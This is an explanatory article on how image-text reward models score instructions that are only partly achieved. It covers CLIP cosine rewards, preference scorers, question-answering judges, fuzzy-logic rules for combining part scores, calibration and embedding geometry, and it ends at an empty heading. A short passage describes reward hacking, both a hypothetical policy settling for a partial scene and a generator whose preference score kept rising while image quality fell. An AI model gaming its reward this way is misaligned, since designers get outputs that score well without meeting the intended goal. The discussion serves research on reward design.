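# How Image-Text Reward Models Score Goals That Are Only Partly Achieved

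## Image-text rewards and goals with several parts

An image-text reward model is a neural network trained to take a picture and a sentence and return a number for how well they match. Engineers use these numbers to train robots and simulated agents from written instructions, and to improve programs that generate images from text. One model can score many tasks, so engineers don't have to write a separate reward for each. But most instructions ask for several things at once, and the model returns a single number for all of them.

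Take the instruction "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" and four images:

- **Correct:** a red cube stands to the left of a blue sphere.
- **Sphere missing:** the red cube stands alone.
- **Colours swapped:** a blue cube stands to the left of a red sphere.
- **Positions swapped:** the red cube stands to the right of the blue sphere.

How much reward each image should earn depends on the purpose. A client who needs exactly this scene would reward only the correct image. Someone teaching a beginner might also give a small reward for the lone cube, because a learner that never earns any reward gets no information about how to improve. Either choice is defensible. With a learned reward model, though, usually nobody makes the choice, and the rewards depend on the model's training data and training method.

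The instruction has five parts, or requirements that can be checked separately: there is a cube, there is a sphere, the cube is red, the sphere is blue, and the cube is left of the sphere. For the client it is a conjunctive goal, which is achieved only when every part holds. It is also a relational goal, since it requires a relation between the two objects that their presence alone doesn't guarantee. The positions-swapped image has the right objects in the right colours and still fails. The colours-swapped image contains both red and blue, but on the wrong shapes. It fails at binding, which Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, define as the ability to link attributes to the objects they belong to. Partial credit is whatever the three faulty images earn for the parts they do contain.

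### From a sentence to a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The reward is the designer's only way to specify what the agent should do. An image generator can be trained the same way, with the generator as the policy and a reward given for the finished picture.

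The best-known way to turn a sentence into a reward starts with CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is a dual encoder: one network turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and text match. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained both networks contrastively. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts the networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion false pairings per step. They had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but the model learned far more slowly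 that way than with contrastive training, which only requires matching each text as a whole to its image.

Matching captions to images in contrastive training is easier than it looks, because in a random batch the caption of the cube-and-sphere picture competes with captions about dogs and kitchens, and hardly ever with the same caption with the colours swapped. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argued that a model can therefore do well in contrastive training without learning word order or binding. They tested image search on standard datasets and found that most models lost only a little accuracy when the words in the captions were shuffled, or when the images were cut into pieces and rearranged. Extending this result from search to training is a hypothesis, but a reasonable one, since contrastive training is in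 effect a search exercise.

To turn CLIP into a reward, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the similarity score as it stands:

R(s) = (t · v(s)) / (‖t‖ ‖v(s)‖)

Here t is the vector for the instruction, v(s) is the vector for a picture of the state s, the dot is the inner product, and the bars denote length. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An agent trained this way on "a humanoid robot kneeling" receives the cosine for each new frame as its reward. The formula has no separate terms for the parts of a goal and no threshold at which the task counts as finished.

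Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, added a threshold for success. They compared each image with the goal and with a set of other goals from the same environment, converted the similarities into probabilities that sum to one, and gave a reward of 1 if the goal's probability passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. A partly achieved goal can still receive the full reward. If the other goals include nothing like "a red cube on its own", an image of the lone cube may well fit the full instruction better than it fits any of them.

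### Scorers trained on preferences, and judges that answer questions

Three kinds of learned scorer are in common use. One is the dual encoder, and another learns from human choices. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which learned from choices made in a web app. Users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model on more than half a million of these choices so that it would score the preferred image in each pair higher. PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the original CLIP model.

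These kinds overlap, since PickScore is a dual encoder trained as a preference scorer. Later preference scorers have dropped the two separate encoders. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) feeds the prompt and image together into a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and trains it on 1.17 million comparisons.

Fidelity to the prompt is only one part of what people judge when they choose between images. The annotators for HPSv3 also weighed aesthetics and overall coherence. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favours the more attractive image over the more faithful one. A preference scorer may therefore rank an attractive image of a lone cube above a drab but correct scene. This need not reflect a fault in its training, because many people would make the same choice.

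The question-answering judge is a vision-language model that scores an image by the probability it assigns to the right answer to a question about the image. In the simplest version, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), the question is whether the image shows the prompt, and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes". Other judges break the prompt up first. *TIFA* (2023) generates multiple-choice questions from the prompt, has a model answer them from the image, and reports the share of correct answers. This gives partial credit by design, so an image scores 0.8 if four of five answers are correct.

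Current systems use both forms. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 182,000 yes/no questions written for 10,000 training prompts. Its reward includes both the fraction of "yes" answers and a preference score. *VLAW* (2026) gives a judge a video of a robot's attempt and a single yes/no question about whether it succeeded. Plain yes/no answers would have rewarded too many failed attempts, so *VLAW* credits an attempt only when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. This threshold makes the reward stricter but does not make the judge check each part of the task separately.

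*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and places CLIP-style compatibility scores, such as the plain cosine reward, at the earliest stage. Recent models train on examples from many robot tasks, including failed and partly completed attempts. The cosine reward is still the clearest case to study, because its formula is explicit and nobody designed how it scores partly completed tasks.

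### Which input varies

People use these scores in three ways, which differ in what changes from one score to the next. In image search, the text stays fixed and the score ranks existing pictures; caption search fixes the picture instead. To evaluate a generator, a tester scores one or more images for each of many prompts and averages the results, so both inputs change. In policy training, the text stays fixed and the policy produces the images being scored. Rocamonde and colleagues compute the vector for the goal text once and reuse it for the whole run.

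Liang and colleagues point out that choosing among finished candidates only requires the score to rank them correctly, whereas in training a policy optimises against the score. Selection encounters the scorer's mistakes only by chance, but a policy in training drifts towards them wherever they raise its reward.

The direction of a test therefore affects how its results should be read. Each example in the *Winoground* (2022) test set has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The text score counts an example as solved if the scorer picks the right caption for both images. The image score requires the right image for both captions, which is the direction that training uses. Random guessing solves 25% of examples either way, and Lin and colleagues give human scores of 89.5% for text and 88.5% for image. According to *Adding simple structure at inference improves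 Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP has a text score of 31% and an image score of only 11%. SigLIP 2, a newer dual encoder, scores 37% and 13%.

A likely reason for scores below chance is that the two captions receive nearly the same vector. The image that better fits their shared words then scores higher under both captions, so the example fails. Winoground also requires some common sense and world knowledge, so not every failure is a binding failure. Still, a scorer's ability to tell captions apart is weak evidence that it can steer a policy towards the right image.

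### Three hypotheses and what they predict

How, then, might a scorer treat the four images? One hypothesis is that the score behaves like a logical conjunction. It is high only when every part holds, so the weakest part decides. (Logicians have a family of rules for "and" on graded scores, the t-norms.) Another is that it behaves like an average, with each part adding its share. The remaining hypothesis is that it treats the instruction as a bag of words, an unordered collection in which "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" each find a match or do not, whatever belongs to what. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions are these:

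| Image | Conjunction | Average of the five parts | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sphere missing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Colours swapped | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Positions swapped | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Real scorers do not use this scale, and a cosine of 0.3 may be a good match, so the predictions concern the order of the images and the gaps between their scores. The image without the sphere distinguishes the conjunction from the average and the bag of words, but it does little to distinguish those two from each other. The swapped images are needed for that.

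Tests built on plain nouns cannot distinguish an average over the concepts from a bag of concepts, because there are no attributes to bind. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) sort photographs by whether they contain both of two named things, only one, or neither. This is a clean test of conjunction, because a query for both should rank every photograph containing both above all the others. But it cannot separate averaging from a bag of concepts, and Alshehri and colleagues treat them as a single effect.

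The average's predictions also depend on how one divides the instruction into parts. With three parts ("a red cube", "a blue sphere", and the first to the left of the second), the colours-swapped image contains neither object and scores 0, while the lone cube scores a third. With the five parts in the table, the colours-swapped image scores higher than the lone cube. A scorer could also require all four words but ignore binding, in which case it would reject the lone cube and give both swapped images full scores. Separate experiments are therefore needed to test how a scorer combines the parts and whether its parts include the bindings.

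The answers matter most when something optimises the score. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated reward without achieving what the designer intended. An example would be a policy that stops with only the cube because adding the sphere brings too little extra reward.

Baumli and colleagues looked for gaming in their agents and saw none within their training budget. Ban and colleagues did see it when they trained an image generator on a preference score alone. The score kept rising, while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. Part of their remedy was the checklist of yes/no questions, whose score is itself an average over parts.

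## Rules for combining the scores of parts

An aggregator is any rule that combines the scores of several parts into a single score, and averaging is only one option. The choice of aggregator determines how much a missing part affects an image's score. The rules are easier to understand if we assume for now that each part of an instruction already has a trustworthy score between 0 (plainly not achieved) and 1 (fully achieved). The raw output of a model like CLIP does not meet this assumption.

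### What makes a rule an "and"

In ordinary logic "A and B" is true when both halves are true and false otherwise. Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, needs a rule T(a, b) that also covers the values in between. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, use the standard definition, under which T is a t-norm if it meets four conditions:

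- **Commutative:** T(a, b) = T(b, a), so the order of the parts doesn't matter.
- **Associative:** T(T(a, b), c) = T(a, T(b, c)), so the grouping doesn't matter either.
- **Monotone:** raising the score of a part never lowers the result.
- **Neutral at 1:** T(a, 1) = a, so a fully achieved part leaves the score of the rest unchanged.

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) also lists the condition T(a, 0) = 0, which follows from the others. By monotonicity, T(a, 0) is at most T(1, 0), which is 0 by neutrality. So under any t-norm, if any part scores 0, the whole scores 0.

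Three t-norms account for most practical use:

| Rule | Two parts | n parts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(a, b) | the lowest of x₁, …, xₙ |
| Product | a · b | x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) |

Associativity gives the n-part forms, since one can combine two parts, then combine the result with the next part, and so on. For the Łukasiewicz rule the outcome is less obvious, and Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, prove it by induction. While the running score is positive, each new part adds its own score and subtracts 1, and once the running score reaches 0 it stays there. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the same rule in a way that is easier to picture:

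1 − min(1, (1 − x₁) + … + (1 − xₙ))

Each part's shortfall from 1 comes off the total until nothing is left.

No t-norm can exceed the minimum. Since b is at most 1, monotonicity makes T(a, b) at most T(a, 1), which is a. By commutativity, T(a, b) is also at most b. The lowest t-norm is the drastic product, which returns the lower score if the other is exactly 1, and returns 0 otherwise. No t-norm can be lower, because neutrality fixes the value wherever one of the scores is 1, and no score can be below 0. T-norms can therefore disagree only when at least two parts score below 1. If only one does, they all return its score.

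### Why the averages are not t-norms

The arithmetic mean fails the neutrality condition. Combining a with 1 gives (1 + a)/2, which is above a unless a is 1. A missing sphere (0) and a perfect cube (1) together score 0.5, whereas every t-norm gives 0. The mean is a compensatory aggregator, so the cube's high score makes up for the missing sphere. The mean also fails associativity. Averaging 0 and 1 gives 0.5, and averaging that with another 1 gives 0.75, but averaging the two 1s first and then averaging the result with 0 gives 0.5.

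The geometric mean, the nth root of the product, is stricter than the arithmetic mean. Like a t-norm, it is 0 if any part scores 0. But combining a score a between 0 and 1 with a perfect 1 gives √a, which is higher than the a that a t-norm would give. For example, parts scoring 0.25 and 1 have a combined score of 0.5. Both means are used to score images, and the question-based scorer Soft-TIFA has a version with each.

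Some t-norms also allow trade-offs between parts, as means do. For a fixed number of parts, the product ranks images in the same order as the geometric mean, because taking an nth root never changes an order. The Łukasiewicz rule ranks images in the same order as the arithmetic mean wherever it is above 0, since both depend only on the sum. For example, if one image has part scores of 0.6 and 1 and another has 0.8 and 0.8, the Łukasiewicz rule gives both 0.6. The product gives the balanced image a slightly higher score, 0.64 against 0.6, and the minimum gives it 0.8 against 0.6. Of these three t-norms, only the minimum completely prevents strong parts from compensating for a weak one. Under every t-norm, however, the total never exceeds the score of the weakest part.

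Someone who only wants the best of a hundred images for one prompt can use either the product or the geometric mean and get the same image. The choice between them matters for a fixed pass mark, for comparing prompts of different lengths, and for training, where the size of the gap between two rewards matters as well as their order.

### Reading the scores as probabilities

A score of 0.9 for "the cube is red" could mean that the cube's colour is close to pure red, or that the scorer gives a 90% probability that the cube is red. In the second case, there is also a probability that both parts of a goal hold, and a rule for combining scores can be judged by whether it gives that probability correctly.

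The scores of the parts alone don't settle this. "A and B" can't be more probable than A or than B, so the minimum is an upper bound. For a lower bound, add the probability that A fails to the probability that B fails. The chance that at least one fails is no larger than this sum, so

P(A and B) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(A)) − (1 − P(B)) = P(A) + P(B) − 1

The probability that parts A and B both hold is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Since a probability can't be negative, the lower bound is max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is the Łukasiewicz rule. If A and B are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities. If each part has probability 0.9, the probability that both hold ranges from 0.8, when they never fail together, to 0.9, when they always do. Under independence it is 0.81.

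For a single finished image, the uncertainty is in the scorer's judgment, because the cube in the picture is either red or it isn't. Independence then means that a mistake about one part doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another, and the parts of an ordinary instruction often violate this. For example, "the cube is red" can't be true unless "there is a cube" is true. Suppose a judge gives both statements 0.8 because it can't tell whether a red object is a cube or a cylinder. The chance that both are true is then 0.8, which is the minimum of the two scores. Their product, 0.64, is too low because it counts the same doubt twice. The product is too high when the parts depend on competing readings of the image. If a blurred picture shows one object that is equally likely to be the cube or the sphere, each part gets 0.5 and the product is 0.25, but the chance that both are there is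 0, which is the score the Łukasiewicz rule gives.

The right t-norm therefore depends on how the instruction was divided and how the scorer's errors are correlated. A designer can make the product t-norm more accurate by choosing parts that don't contain one another.

### Two cases with ten parts

The rules diverge more as instructions get longer. Compare an image that achieves nine parts perfectly and almost completely misses the tenth with an image that achieves all ten parts fairly well:

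| Rule | Nine parts at 1, one at 0.05 | All ten parts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.05 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.9 |

The t-norms agree in the first case because only one part scores below 1. The arithmetic mean gives 0.905, slightly more than it gives the image with ten good parts, so a designer who used it to choose between the two would pick the image that lacks something the instruction asked for. The geometric mean orders the images correctly but still gives the first image 0.74. Because it takes a tenth root, a part has to score very close to 0 to bring the total near 0. With the weak part at 0.001, the geometric mean is still 0.50.

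In the second case, the t-norms give scores from 0 to 0.9, and which is right depends on what 0.9 means. If it means "very nearly achieved", the image is very nearly right and the minimum gives a sensible score. If it means a 90% chance, and the errors are independent, the image has only about a one-in-three chance of being fully correct. If the errors are not independent, that chance can even be 0. For example, if ten images each lack a different part, every part is present in nine of the ten images, but no image is complete.

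The product and the Łukasiewicz rule also give lower scores to longer instructions, even when each part is done equally well. If every part of an image scores 0.9, the product is 0.81 for a two-part instruction and 0.35 for a ten-part one, so only the first would reach a pass mark of 0.5. The minimum and the two means give 0.9 in both cases. This makes scores easier to compare across prompts but hides that longer instructions offer more chances to fail.

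### What each rule does to the learning signal

A rule can define "and" well but still be hard to train with. Neural networks learn from gradients. An input's gradient is the rate at which the output rises when that input rises a little. Training uses these gradients to adjust the network, so an input with a gradient of 0 gets no correction.

When scores are combined by taking the minimum, the lowest score has a gradient of 1 and all the others have 0, so training works on only one part at a time. This is efficient if that part is the problem. But if the scorer gave it a low score by mistake, the whole learning signal goes to a part that doesn't need fixing. Van Krieken and colleagues make a similar point about general rules with exceptions. In their example, a network trained on "all ravens are black" with the minimum would get its only correction from a raven that had been painted red.

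With n parts, the Łukasiewicz rule has a gradient of 1 for every part when the scores sum to more than n − 1, and 0 when they sum to less. With two parts, for example, nothing is learned when the scores sum to less than 1. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that if scores are spread evenly over all possible combinations, the gradient is nonzero for only 1/n! of them, which is a half for two parts, a sixth for three and less than one in three million for ten. Real scores are not spread evenly, but a learner that begins with mostly low scores will begin where the gradient is 0.

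Under the product, the gradient for each part is the product of all the other scores. This works well in the first ten-part case, where the weak part gets a gradient of 1 and each good part gets 0.05. But when several parts are weak, they shrink one another's gradients. With two parts at 0.1, each gets a gradient of just 0.1, although this is where the learner most needs correction. Taking the logarithm solves this problem because the log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the gradient for each part becomes 1/xᵢ, whatever the other scores are. A part at 0.05 then gets a gradient of 20 and a finished part gets 1.

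The arithmetic mean of n part scores has a gradient of 1/n with respect to each score, whatever the scores are. Much of its appeal is that this gradient never vanishes, but the gradient is also no larger for a missing part than for the others.

These gradients matter directly when training differentiates through the rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the final number, so a flat rule instead does harm by giving a reward of 0 to attempts that differ in quality.

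### Experiments that compared the rules

Most of the experimental evidence comes from neurosymbolic learning, in which researchers train a neural network on logical statements as well as examples, so the rule for "and" is part of the training objective. Results differ on which rule is best.

Evans and Grefenstette built a system that learns small logic programs from examples, such as a definition of "even number" or "grandparent". They ran it on 20 tasks, with 200 random starts for each combining rule, and counted the runs that found a program that worked on new data. The product was best or tied for best on 19 tasks. For "grandparent", it succeeded in 96.5% of runs, compared with 61% for the minimum and none for the Łukasiewicz rule. The Łukasiewicz rule failed in every run on five tasks, including this one. The product did worse than the minimum on a task about multiples of five, where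 it succeeded in 14% of runs and the minimum in 35%.

Hazra and De Raedt reached the opposite conclusion. Their reinforcement learning agent learns readable rules for tasks such as stacking blocks, and they chose the Łukasiewicz rule because it worked better than the alternatives in their experiments. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is hard to know how large or consistent the advantage was.

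The best rule may depend on what it is used for. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits using labels for 1% of the images and logical statements about the rest. Without the logic, its accuracy was 95.2%. When they varied the rule that combines a statement's truth over many pairs of images, accuracy was 96.3% with the log of the product, 86.6% with the minimum and 78.2% with the Łukasiewicz rule. They then varied the "and" inside the statements, together with its matching "or", on a related task about digits that sum to nine. There the Łukasiewicz rule did best, at 97.0%, while the product and the minimum both fell to about 20%.

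Van Krieken and colleagues explain the reversal by the number of inputs. An "and" inside a statement joins only two things, so the flat region of the Łukasiewicz rule is much less of an obstacle. This explanation can't be complete, because the programs in Evans and Grefenstette's study also join two conditions at a time, and the Łukasiewicz rule did worst there. The product rule also got 96.1% on the sum-to-nine task when van Krieken and colleagues used product-based versions of all the logical operators together. The drop to 20% came from combining the product with operators of other kinds.

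Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, also found that how well a rule for "and" works depends on the logic around it. They trained networks to recognise digits and to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of two digits. Two of their systems used the same product rule for "and" and differed only in how they handled "if … then". With 1,000 labelled digits, one reached 88.0% on the arithmetic and the other 76.9%. The minimum rule reached 87.3% and the Łukasiewicz rule 75.9%, but both needed extra assumptions because their training was unstable.

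The same study shows that a rule can follow ordinary logic closely without being good for training. Medina Grespan and colleagues measured how well each system preserves statements that ordinary logic counts as true whether their parts are true or false. The Łukasiewicz rule did best. For example, "A and not A" should always be false. If A has score a, the Łukasiewicz rule gives a + (1 − a) − 1 = 0 for any a, while at a = 0.5 the product gives 0.25 and the minimum gives 0.5.

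Across these studies, the product or its logarithm is the safest default for training, but the results vary too much with the set-up to say it is the best rule. All of the studies measured how well a network learns when the rule is part of its training objective, and none tested which rule gives the best reward for an image.

### Adding rewards so that the sum acts as an "and"

The rules so far need scores between 0 and 1, but a reward model trained on preferences returns a number with no fixed range. When engineers have several such models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, they commonly add the outputs. A plain sum is compensatory, so a high score from one model can offset a low score from another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to transform the rewards before adding them so that the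 sum acts as a logical "and".

Their reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how likely people are to prefer one output to the other:

P(y is preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Wang and colleagues choose a reference output for each prompt and define an output as "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability that an output is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the output's reward, r_ref is the reference's reward, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

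Next they ask what the training should maximise. Language models usually train under a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a known result describes the best possible outcome. The trained model produces each output with its original probability multiplied by exp(u/γ), where u is the quantity being maximised and γ is the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues want a model that favours outputs in proportion to their chance of being good, so they want the multiplier to be P(good) raised to the power 1/γ. The two multipliers are equal if

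u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref)

With several properties, "good" means good on all of them, and u becomes the log of the probability that all hold. The separate reward models don't determine this probability, for the same reason that the scores of the parts don't determine the probability of "A and B". Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and output, the judgements on the different properties are independent. The probabilities then multiply, the logs add, and

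u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

This is the log of the product rule, now derived from a goal for training.

In their example, one output has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The raw reward, measured from the reference, is the log of the odds. The odds are 9 and 9 for the balanced output, and 9/11 and 99 for the lopsided one. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the raw rewards add up to the same total and training favours neither output. Under the transformed sum, the balanced output has a 0.81 chance of being good on both properties and the lopsided one has about 0.45, so training favours the balanced output by a factor of 1.8.

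Even a simple average of the probabilities would prefer the balanced output here, by 0.9 to 0.72. The raw sum lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another more than the average does, because log-odds keep growing as a probability approaches 1. Raising one property's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an output's relative probability by about 10 under the raw reward and by 1.01 under the transformed one (with γ = 1). After the transformation, raising an already high score adds little to the total, but a low score can still reduce it by any amount.

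Wang and colleagues tested this by training a language model to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the original model's median on both properties. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum of raw rewards, and the answers had more balanced scores. The transformed sum also did better when they drew several answers from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. That test left little opportunity for reward hacking, so they credit the gain mainly to the "and" effect. The experiment concerned text and two broad properties. Independence is a stronger assumption for the parts of a picture, because a judge that misidentifies an object will tend to get its colour and position wrong too.

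### Why a raw cosine needs calibration

Applying any of these rules to a dual encoder requires a score for each part, which a single cosine for the whole instruction doesn't provide. One could compute separate cosines for "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", but these are still not degrees of truth.

All the rules assume that a fully achieved part scores 1, but with CLIP a good match may have a cosine of only about 0.3. The product rule would then cut the total by about 70% for each additional part that the image matches. The Łukasiewicz rule would return 0 for every image, since two scores of 0.3 sum to far less than 1.

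Taking the minimum of the part scores works only if the scores of different parts are comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a red cube" scores 0.30 when the cube is there and 0.22 when it isn't, while "a blue sphere" scores 0.21 when the sphere is there and 0.15 when it isn't. An image with both objects gets a minimum of 0.21, and so does an image with only the sphere. The minimum doesn't detect that the cube is missing, because the sphere scores lower when present than the cube does when absent.

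CLIP's training gives no reason to expect a common scale. The contrastive objective compares the similarities within a batch, and adding the same constant to all of them would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't fix a value at which a match is complete. Preference training constrains scores even less. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. This is why their method needs a reference for each prompt. When they applied the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 instead, the trained model did worse than with the raw reward.

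Calibration supplies the missing scale. One collects images with and without the part, computes their cosines, and fits a rising curve from the cosine to the share of images that contain the part. A calibrated score of 0.8 then means that about 80% of the images with that cosine contain the part. As the cube and the sphere show, different parts may need different curves. Stretching the cosines to fill the range from 0 to 1 is not an adequate substitute, because the result depends on the endpoints. If 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.3 becomes 1, cosines of 0.26 and 0.28 become 0.6 and 0.8, and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.4. If 0.1 becomes 0 instead, the same cosines become 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule gives 0.7.

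A question-answering judge already returns a probability, but that number needs the same check, because a model can assign 0.95 to "Yes" and be right less than 95% of the time. A calibration curve is also reliable only for images like those used to fit it. A curve fitted to photographs may be wrong for frames from a robot simulator, and the images a policy produces keep changing during training.

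Calibration also cannot add information that the score lacks. If an image with a red cube and a blue sphere gets the same cosine similarities as one with the colours swapped, any calibration curve will give the two images the same probabilities, so any aggregator will give them the same combined score.

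## What cosine similarity can and cannot represent

The way the encoders combine several things into one vector determines whether a cosine score can distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. The simplest way is to add the vectors for the individual things.

### The score of a sum

Suppose the text encoder's vector for "A and B" is a weighted sum of its vectors for "A" and "B", with weights α and β. An inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the score of an image v is

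cos(v, "A and B") = (α · s_A + β · s_B) / ‖α t_A + β t_B‖

Here t_A and t_B are the vectors for the two phrases, and s_A and s_B are the image's cosines with each phrase alone. The denominator is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The score is therefore a weighted average of s_A and s_B up to a constant factor. This makes it compensatory, meaning that a high cosine with one phrase can offset a low cosine with the other.

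Such a score can still put complete images first. With equal weights, and the same range of scores for both parts, every image with both parts beats every image with one if

lowest present − highest absent > highest present − lowest present

For complete images to always outscore incomplete ones, the score gap between having a part and lacking it must be larger than the spread among images that have it. If each of two parts scores between 0.28 and 0.30 when present and at most 0.22 when absent, complete images total at least 0.56 and incomplete ones at most 0.52. If the scores for a present part instead range from 0.26 to 0.32, a complete image may total only 0.52, while an image with only a very typical cube can reach 0.54.

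Scores based on CLIP vectors can detect composed concepts cleanly. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) represented each concept by the average CLIP vector of all images showing it, then trained a linear model to predict a composed concept from the scores of its components. The mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, reached 0.971 on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple shapes.

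A reward model can rank pictures correctly and still give partial credit to incomplete ones. As an idealised case, suppose each object has its own direction at right angles to the others, and the vector for a picture or text is the sum of its objects' vectors, scaled to length 1. A picture with k of the n requested objects and nothing else then has a cosine of √(k/n) with the instruction. One object out of two scores 0.71, and nine out of ten score 0.95. These scores are higher than the plain average, k/n, because the scaled vector for a picture with fewer objects has a larger component along each one. A cut-off just above the highest incomplete score would limit the reward to pictures with every requested object, but the plain cosine reward has no cut-off.

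The same scaling lowers the score when a picture contains many objects, because a single object's label has a cosine of 1/√k with a picture of k objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that in real photographs, too, the similarity between a picture and the labels of its objects falls as objects are added. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels matched the photographs about as well as they matched random noise.

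For binding, no cut-off helps if the addition goes all the way down to single words:

(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

The two instructions have the same vector, so any image gets the same score for both. But if "red cube" has its own vector that isn't just "red" plus "cube", adding the vectors of whole objects keeps each color paired with its shape.

Real text vectors needn't be exact sums. Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for "A and B" into a weighted sum of t_A and t_B and a remainder at right angles to both, which is always possible. The sum contributes only a weighted average of the scores for A and B, so any extra penalty for a missing part has to come from the remainder, which has little influence in CLIP. Even a large remainder would help only if the image encoder moved image vectors in that direction when both parts were present.

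### The argument that no ideal space exists

Kang and colleagues argue that these failures come from the geometry of the space and that better training can't remove them. They imagine encoders that can place every picture and text anywhere on a sphere of unit vectors, and they set four conditions:

- **Content:** A picture matches the names of its objects better than the names of absent ones. Pictures of one object in different colours or positions are closer together than pictures of different objects.
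- **Binding:** A picture of a red car is closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is. A red car with a black ball doesn't get the same vector as a black car with a red ball.
- **Space:** Changing an object's location or its relation to another object changes the vector, and pictures that share a location or relation are closer than pictures that don't.
- **Negation:** "Not a chair" is far from "chair" and from pictures of chairs. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer together than "chair" and "penguin".

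They state in the abstract that no space can meet any two of these conditions at once, but they prove this only for the three of the six pairs that include content.

The proof for binding starts with a picture of two objects, x and y. Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector v that is as close as possible to the vectors of x and y and as far as possible from those of all other objects. This means maximising

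v · x + v · y − (the sum of v · z over every other object z)

which equals v · (2x + 2y − S), where S is the sum of all the object vectors. If those vectors point evenly in all directions, S is close to zero, and the best v points along x + y.

Next they add colour. The vector for a red car has to stay close to "car" and move towards the word "red", so they write it as (1 − δ) · car + p · red, where δ is small. The number p depends only on the angle between the object and the word. A ball that is as unrelated to "red" as the car is gets the same p, and both objects get the same coefficient q for "black". A scene with a red car and a black ball then has a vector along

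(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p · red + q · black

A scene with a black car and a red ball gives exactly the same expression as one with a red car and a black ball, so the binding condition fails. When Kang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors in a simulation, the cosine between the two scenes stayed close to 1.

Each picture gets a small displacement that depends on its spatial layout. If picture P shares a location with picture Q and a relation with picture R, P's displacement should lean towards both Q's and R's. But the best placement makes Q's and R's displacements exact opposites, so P's can't lean towards both. For negation, the best vector for "not a chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" end up as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", even though many pictures fit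 both negated descriptions.

### A proof that requires perfect scores

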